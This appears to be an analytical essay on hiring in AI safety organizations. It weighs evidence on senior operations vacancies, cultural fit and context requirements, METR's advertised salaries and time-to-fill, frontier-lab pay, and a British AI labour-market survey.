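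A field-builder who had taught BlueDot's courses replied that poor cultural fit could explain much of the pattern. If a candidate clearly won't fit, an early rejection saves everyone time. Feedback about fit is hard to give without seeming rude, and it may teach candidates to hide the problem. The field-builder also thought that being rejected at the first stage in some rounds and the last stage in others was a bad sign, because the candidate had failed both a quick check and a careful one.

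A candidate could reach several final rounds without getting an offer by chance alone. If four employers each hire one of four equally good finalists, a candidate who is a finalist for all four jobs has a (3/4)⁴, or about 32 percent, chance of getting no offers. Early rejections are also weak evidence of ability when employers skim applications, and fellowship scores do a poor job of distinguishing similar applicants. A final-round rejection is stronger evidence against a candidate when the employer rejects every finalist and leaves the job open, as seems to have happened in many of the senior operations searches.

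Coming second also doesn't show that a candidate was good enough to hire. Open Philanthropy's staff recalled rounds in which they would probably have hired nobody without the top few applicants. A person who came second to an excellent hire may still be well worth recommending, and the field-builder agreed that employers might refer somebody who had narrowly missed. But the field-builder thought employers definitely shouldn't recommend a runner-up they had rejected for poor cultural fit. That assumes a bad fit at one organization would be a bad fit at another, which is less likely between, say, a small research group and a policy institute.

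Another reader suggested that some organizations aren't ready for senior staff. Senior jobs carry authority, and a young founder may be uncomfortable handing decisions to someone who might disagree. On this view, rejections for cultural fit and searches that never end can be ways to avoid hiring someone who would change how the organization works. Cultural fit can also refer to specific norms. Participants in the team's earlier interviews described norms such as explaining one's reasoning in great detail and giving little weight to convention, which some committed people find hard to work with. It would be easier to tell these two explanations apart if employers named the norm a candidate had trouble with.

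The field-builder was skeptical of the recruiter's diagnosis, and they disagreed about whether the needed talent had already applied. But both thought that so many hiring rounds ending without a hire suggested a desperate need for more talent.

### Why employers require context

gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, described a highly skilled professional who couldn't understand being turned down in the first round for a chief of staff job at Open Philanthropy, then attended an effective altruism conference and said the reason had become clear. gergo put the rejection down to missing context.

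The article lists many kinds of context, including knowing what the field's organizations do and how they expect their work to help, understanding the different ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and having volunteered or taken part in programs. The list also covers a dozen or so well-known people, books such as *Superintelligence*, and the effect on effective altruism of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of these matter to the work itself, since a director who doesn't understand how a project could backfire may approve a harmful one. Others, such as time spent on the right online forums, mostly show that a person has been around the community for a while.

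gergo expects managers to worry about how much they would have to argue over strategy with a newcomer who doesn't share their basic assumptions. They may also assume that older people are harder to persuade, which gergo thinks is probably true on average, though without giving evidence. For senior jobs that require a lot of context, managers may therefore choose a less experienced insider.

The field-builder who answered the recruiter gave two more reasons. An employee who understands only one function is hard to promote into a broader role. An organization also implicitly vouches for anyone it hires, and another employer may then give that person a job they aren't suited to.

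Context on AI safety matters less in operations, communications and experimental research than in fundraising, field-building and upper management, gergo estimates. A director of operations belongs in both groups because the job can include strategy as well as routine systems. The recruiter believed that many organizations demand excellent knowledge of AI safety even for the routine part of the job.

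People also disagree about how long it takes to learn context. Some participants in the earlier employer interviews thought a few weeks could be enough for a senior professional. A candidate with more than 12 years' experience building organizations agreed. The candidate had received several early rejections for having no background in AI safety, although the jobs involved setting up finance, compliance and other systems. The candidate proposed that employers select for competence and teach context afterward.

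One reader doubted that anyone could learn enough in weeks without extensive individual mentoring, and suspected that nobody provides it. In this reader's experience, people can easily reduce someone else's worldview to a few points and wrongly believe they understand it. The two sides may have had different standards in mind, since learning which organizations exist and what they worry about could take a few weeks, while learning to predict where two research directors will disagree probably takes much longer.

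If the skeptic is right about mentoring, experienced outsiders face the same bottleneck as juniors because they too need time from the field's few senior insiders, though presumably for a shorter period and on fewer subjects. Some outsiders are hired. The panel announcement *AI Safety Needs Generalists* introduces Joping Chai, who became people and operations manager at Apollo Research after jobs at a consultancy, an online retailer and a Singaporean government division. It adds that referrals and familiarity with the field still matter most in hiring.

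### Strong applicants and unfilled jobs

In February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* how a field could be short of talent when each new job seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two reasons. Applicants with great credentials often don't match the job, which may require a lot of context and a particular set of skills. And a field can need more people while its organizations lack the management capacity to take them on, a limit that employers also described to MATS Research.

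Nick replied that the first reason describes any competitive labor market. An employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who needs the least training, and can be this selective only because there are so many. Nick contrasted this with technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which expanded quickly and hired people who weren't yet a perfect match. Nick answered the second reason by saying that organizations with money could spend it on middle managers and training if management were what held them back.

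Nick's argument works well for jobs that employers fill easily, but it doesn't explain why most of the senior operations searches in the recruiter's count were unfilled, since even a picky employer with plenty of suitable applicants should end up hiring one of them. Barnes's first reason fits those searches better, if the employers are right about what the jobs require. Hiring middle managers is also a difficult remedy, because experienced managers are among the people employers say they can't find. Some organizations could train the managers they have. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, new managers in the field typically receive no training, and one resident was testing a series of workshops for them.

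Alex Parry, another participant in the discussion, had spoken with many mid-career professionals and thought employers valued experience within effective altruism so highly that a candidate with two years of it could beat someone who had held much more responsible jobs elsewhere. Ula Zarosa told Nick that thousands of people may apply but only a small percentage meet very specific criteria, and that experienced people have few good programs for learning what employers want. Both were talking about effective altruism organizations in general, and Zarosa didn't claim to know the AI side well.

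### Senior managers who never apply

Some suitable people may never apply. One contributor to the wider debate, who had worked with many senior managers, said they usually change jobs when a headhunter or former colleague approaches them. They rarely compete with 200 other applicants, though they will accept tests and long interviews once they have a serious chance. They also have little time for a six-week course or a long reading list. A hiring round that begins with an essay about AI risk would therefore lose many of them, even those who might do the job well.

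According to gergo, employers approach people directly because open rounds take a lot of time and because managers in a small community believe they can find most of the eligible people through their contacts. Of about 200 open jobs the recruiter was tracking in 2026, only about 110 were fully accessible to the public. But if employers mainly approach people they already know, a capable executive in another industry won't hear about the job.

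Headhunters could fill this gap, but their reach is limited. 80,000 Hours says its headhunting service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, compared with 187 searches it ran in a single quarter. These figures cover different periods, and some recent searches will still be open. The service also covers jobs at every level. Even so, about half of the people employers end up choosing are not in its large database.

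### An example with several requirements

In this invented example, 200 people with enough management experience apply for senior operations jobs across the field, and every employer has the same requirements.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management experience | All | 200 | 0 |
| Context | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Passing a judgment test | 30% of those left | 18 | 42 |
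| Accepting the pay, location and other terms | 50% of those left | 9 | 9 |

If the field has 12 such jobs, at least three will stay empty. Employers will report a shortage, while 182 experienced people will report that employers turned them down, and both reports will be accurate.

Small changes could close the gap. If 40 percent of applicants had context instead of 30, the pool would grow to 200 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12. It would also reach 12 if two thirds of the 18 accepted better terms. If employers taught context after hiring, and people without it passed the judgment test at the same rate, 30 candidates would be available for the 12 jobs. The shortage would then come from a requirement that employers could drop. But if context takes years to learn, dropping the requirement would only fill the jobs with people who couldn't do them.

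Poor screening would look much the same to an employer. Interviewers might recognize context in only half of the people who have it, because the other half describe their knowledge in unfamiliar words. They would then identify 30 people instead of 60, and only four or five would remain at the end. Employers would conclude that context is rarer than it is, and they couldn't discover the mistake from their own records.

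### Biases in the testimony

Candidates know how long a process took and what they heard afterward, but they don't see the other applicants. Someone who narrowly lost to an excellent applicant may receive the same two-line rejection as someone who never had a chance. Candidates who had found jobs easily were less likely to respond to an article about how hard it is to find one, so the interviews may overstate how common some problems are. They may also have missed other problems, because some candidates hold back criticism of organizations they may need as references.

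Employers see the competition and the test results, but they learn more from hiring a poor director than from rejecting a good one, because they usually never find out about the second mistake. A few hiring managers told the recruiter that they were wary of senior people from outside effective altruism and related communities because of bad experiences with individual hires. The recruiter thought this unfair, since plenty of students also turn out badly and employers keep hiring them. The field-builder replied that it was also unfair to dismiss managers who had kept an open mind, tried such hires and learned from the results. Those managers may have learned something real, but a handful of failures can't show how often experienced outsiders fail.

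*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) is by an Apollo employee who applied unsuccessfully for several jobs before becoming an interviewer, and who thought the process mostly worked as intended. The account may still be one-sided, because the writer was a technical candidate who eventually got in, and it concerns research jobs, where employers can examine code and papers.

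Recruiters can compare many candidates and employers, which no single candidate or employer can do. But they tend to judge people by conversation, and a recruiter trying to place senior candidates will be inclined to think the candidates are good and the employers are mistaken.

### A record that would settle the dispute

Following rejected finalists' careers would reveal more if employers also recorded whether they would have hired each finalist had the first choice declined. When the answer is no, they should give a specific reason, such as weak management, missing context or a named problem with fit. If most of the finalists they would not have hired later struggle or never find similar work, the field is short of suitable people. If many do well, employers are failing to recognize suitable people.

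The developer of Talent Commons, Kairos's shared applicant database, was preparing a pilot with MATS and Constellation in the summer of 2026. The database could provide part of the necessary system by helping employers find each other's runners-up. It would not cover senior managers who never apply, and employers would have little information to share about candidates they rejected early.

A shared database could also spread mistakes. If one employer marks a candidate as a poor fit and four others read the note before interviewing, all five may reject the candidate based on only one independent opinion. To avoid this, a second employer could grade the same work test without seeing the candidate's name, background or earlier scores. Frequent disagreement between the two graders would suggest that employers are missing good people.

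Resolving the dispute over context requires an experiment. Several employers could take experienced candidates they had rejected only for lack of context and offer a randomly chosen half of them a month of teaching with a mentor. Graders who don't know who was taught would then assess everyone's judgment on realistic problems. If the taught group did nearly as well as successful insiders, employers could fill more senior jobs by hiring for experience and setting aside a month of a mentor's time.

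## Pay, time to fill and the wider market for AI staff

Recruiters and employers disagree about whether enough capable senior people exist, and both have reasons to favor their own view. Pay, the length of vacancies and the way employers cover gaps are better evidence because they reflect what employers do. Economists expect a shortage to make pay rise faster than in other occupations and to keep jobs open longer. They also expect employers to respond by hiring less experienced people, training them or promoting their own staff early.

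Each of these signs can have another cause. A slow hiring process also keeps jobs open, and good organizations promote people in any market. The signs are more convincing when several appear together.

In Arrow and Capron's 1959 model, a shortage can last even while pay rises every year. Employers need time to notice that they cannot hire at their current pay and to approve higher pay, and workers need time to hear about better offers.

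An employer may also avoid offering a new hire more because its existing staff would expect the same pay. A hypothetical nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $400,000 a year and can attract another only at $450,000. If it raises everyone to the new rate, the extra researcher costs $450,000 + 20 × $50,000, or $1.45 million a year. The nonprofit might reasonably leave the job open and still report in a survey that it can't find anyone.

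### METR's search for researchers

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities, pays well and publishes its salaries, but Business Insider reported in August 2026 that it was having trouble hiring. The title of 金融界's Chinese-language account of that report, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), means roughly "Even $500,000 a year can't attract people". METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that it would ideally be many times its size of 35 people and could raise the money, but that too few suitable people were available. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study.

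The title exaggerates, because $500,000 was roughly the top of a salary range and METR was hiring people. METR (2026) advertised base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for a "Member of Technical Staff" and was open to "much higher" pay for very experienced and exceptional researchers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, attributes a series of good hires to strong interest from candidates and support from donors. The hires included researchers from top PhD programs, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. METR wrote the report for its supporters and had a reason to present its hiring as a success. Both accounts can be true, because Beth Barnes was talking about a much larger organization.

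METR's advertisements show how its pay has changed:

| Online by | Job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000 to $365,000 |
| May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000 to $420,000 |
| May 2024 | Another technical job | $209,000 to $555,000 |
| December 2025 | (Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of Technical Staff, Research | $250,000 to $450,000 |
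| June 2026 | Member of Technical Staff | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| August 2026 | Platform Engineer, Application Security | $328,000 to $579,000 |
| September 2026 | Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics | $402,048 to $578,583 |

METR seems to have raised the pay on a job that was already open. Its December advertisement, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, and its March advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gave the same pay range. By June, what appears to be the March advertisement offered 14 percent more at the bottom of the range and 12 percent more at the top. The December advertisement also offered a $21,000 bonus for referring someone. An employer with plenty of good applicants would have less reason to raise pay or offer a referral bonus.

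The longer trend is less clear. In 2024, METR advertised maximum pay of $365,000 for research scientists and $420,000 for research engineers, both well below the 2026 figure. But a third METR advertisement that year already offered up to $555,000 for some skills. METR also aims to match the base salaries of AI companies, so its pay may have risen because theirs did, whether or not AI safety had a shortage of its own.

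The two highest-paid jobs in 2026 were in security. One was METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, and the other was a METR cyberforensics job, whose pay was quoted in *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a critical post by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer. According to Ottenheimer, METR advertised the cyberforensics job in the same week it disclosed that someone had used a stolen access key to spend about $600,000 in credits. A sudden need for security staff may explain that salary better than a long-running shortage does, and employers in many other industries want the same engineers.

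METR's growth slowed as its pay rose. It had about 20 staff in late 2024, according to its job advert *Technical Recruiter*, and about 30 by July 2025, according to its *Senior Software Engineer*. It took roughly another year to reach 35. This is consistent with METR having already hired the people who were easiest to find, but staff may also have left, or METR may have become more selective.

METR's shortage may not be of senior people. The December job had "Senior" in its title but no minimum number of years. Applicants had to be able to write analysis code, criticize a research proposal and make progress on vague problems, and some new PhD graduates can do all three. A separate advertisement for a cloud infrastructure engineer required eight years of experience but listed familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. METR therefore seems to be looking mainly for people who can work without much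 supervision. It can still attract very experienced people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists Rif A. Saurous, a longtime Google researcher, among the contributors to METR's November update.

### Frontier company pay and shares

METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, but gives no figures for the labs. METR's president, Chris Painter, said in the August report that METR's pay is close to the companies' but doesn't include shares.

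An employer can match a company's base salary, have money to hire and still make an offer that few company researchers would accept, because companies may also pay in shares. In an invented example, a company pays a researcher a base salary of $450,000 plus shares worth $600,000 a year. Moving to a nonprofit at the same base salary would cut the researcher's pay by 57 percent. To match the company, the nonprofit would have to offer $1.05 million a year in cash, and giving 20 researchers the same raise would add $12 million a year to its budget.

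Painter thought that more company employees might join METR if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If so, the companies already employ capable people, and something other than base pay keeps them there. Painter has an interest in this view, since lawmakers were discussing a bill to require outside safety audits, which METR might carry out. 金融界 also mentions that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it. Many company employees evidently share METR's concerns, although signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs and not all the signers would be suitable.

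Higher pay at one AI safety organization may also shift the shortage to another by drawing away its staff. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote METR's May 2026 risk report, used to work at Coefficient Giving, which has struggled to hire enough grantmakers. A move like this helps METR without increasing the number of people in the field.

### Time to fill, declined offers and promotion

METR posted its researcher advertisement on March 10, 2026 and still had it online on June 12, 94 days later, according to a job board's tracking page. A quarter of the technical AI advertisements in Hannay's data stayed up even longer, so this isn't unusual.

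The 94 days also don't measure how long METR took to fill a job. METR had merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and research stream leads into this one advertisement, and it hired researchers during the same months. The merged advertisement doesn't show whether stream leads took longer to find than engineers, so it can't be used to test for the senior gap. Some of the time goes into selection, since METR's process can include a coding test, take-home tests, several interviews and a work trial of about two days.

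The evidence from other AI safety organizations is also incomplete. The recruiter who counted senior operations searches didn't say how long each one took. Muehlhauser didn't say how many candidates decline Coefficient Giving's offers. GovAI didn't say whether it had looked for outside candidates before promoting its own staff, and promotion is a sign of shortage only if the employer would have preferred someone more experienced.

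METR's 2024 advertisement for a Head of People is a clearer example of substitution. METR offered $275,000 to $315,000 for the full job, but would also consider a less senior person for a narrower role at about $180,000 to $240,000. Hiring the less senior person would have filled the vacancy without meeting the whole need. METR has since made infrastructure contractors permanent staff and advertised to the audience of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, with a challenge to speed up a program that runs on graphics chips. Employers do these things when candidates are scarce, but a growing organization might do them anyway.

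### AI employers in the United Kingdom

If ordinary AI employers have the same trouble, the cause is probably not specific to AI safety. One comparison is the *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which the consultancy Gardiner & Theobald carried out for the British government. The firm sent it to 3,940 organizations, and 119 (3 percent) responded. About two thirds of the respondents were developing commercial AI products, and 82 percent had fewer than 50 staff.

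Thirty-five percent of organizations had found at least one AI vacancy hard to fill. Of the hard-to-fill vacancies, 42 percent were for AI leaders, 44 percent for AI professionals and 14 percent for workers whose main job isn't AI. Gardiner & Theobald concluded that senior positions are particularly difficult to fill, but the figures support this only if leaders made up less than 42 percent of all AI vacancies. That seems likely, because only 14 percent of employees at small and medium-sized organizations were in senior AI roles, though that figure counts staff instead of vacancies and may define "senior" differently.

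The reasons employers gave resemble those in AI safety. Of 64 respondents, 39 cited a lack of suitable candidates and 24 cited competition from other employers, while only 13 cited a lack of applications. Twenty cited a lack of work experience, and 16 said pay demands were too high. Three cited poor career prospects in the job, and none cited their own failure to offer training. These are employers' opinions, and they miss the same things as the AI safety surveys.

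The survey's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It reports that 35 percent of a stated sample of 66, or about 23 organizations, had a hard-to-fill vacancy, yet 64 explained why their vacancies were hard to fill. Even 35 percent of all 119 respondents would be only 42. Some of the 64 may have been describing hiring in general, so the 35 percent is best treated as a rough estimate.

In the British government's 2020 survey of AI employers, 69 percent had a hard-to-fill vacancy, compared with 35 percent in the later survey. Both surveys had low response rates, and different kinds of employers may have answered each time, so the fall may not be real. If it is, hiring became easier for British AI employers while AI safety organizations went on reporting severe difficulty, which would suggest that some of the difficulty is specific to safety organizations.

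Seventy-four percent of the British employers surveyed had filled AI jobs with people whose previous role didn't involve AI, and such people made up 35 percent of those employers' AI workforce. An AI safety organization that requires context on the field excludes many candidates from outside it. Small British employers relied much less on graduates than large ones did, and Gardiner & Theobald suggest that small employers lack the capacity to train them. MATS found the same limit among AI safety organizations, many of which are small, so the supervision bottleneck may be due as much to their size as to their field.

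How much of the gap is specific to AI safety probably depends on the job. METR's researchers and engineers have skills that every AI company wants, so companies would compete for them even if nobody worried about AI risk. A shortage of AI skills explains much less about the unfilled senior operations jobs, since organizations in every industry employ operations directors. Those jobs are more likely unfilled because of the context requirement, the pay and the way employers screen candidates.

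### Too few people, or too few at the pay offered

METR's difficulty could mean that too few people can do the work at any realistic pay, or that enough people can but most won't accept the current pay and terms. The difference is how strongly the number of available candidates responds to pay. A simple model is *N* = *A* × *w*^*ε*, where *N* is the number of candidates, *w* is pay, *A* is a constant, and *ε* is the elasticity, roughly the percentage increase in candidates when pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose a hypothetical employer has 20 jobs but only 12 acceptable candidates at $400,000. If *ε* is 2, raising pay to about $516,000 would attract 20 candidates. If *ε* is 0.2, the employer would have to offer more than $5 million per job.

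Labor supply is usually more elastic for one employer than for the whole field, because a single organization can hire from others in the field. METR might fill its jobs by raising pay modestly, but if every AI safety organization offered the same raise, only hires from outside the field would reduce the overall shortage.

METR's slow growth at high salaries and its willingness to pay exceptional people above its salary range both support the first reading. But it raised that range only a few months before the August report, which left little time for the change to affect hiring. It also didn't offer shares, and it strongly prefers people who can work in its Berkeley office. METR has not yet tested whether matching everything a company offers would attract more people.

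The second reading is therefore more convincing for experienced research engineers. Frontier companies employ people with these skills, and most would have to take a large pay cut to join a nonprofit. The first reading is more plausible for people who can invent new ways to test AI models and lead a team doing it. Few people have done that work for long, and higher salaries can't quickly give others that experience.
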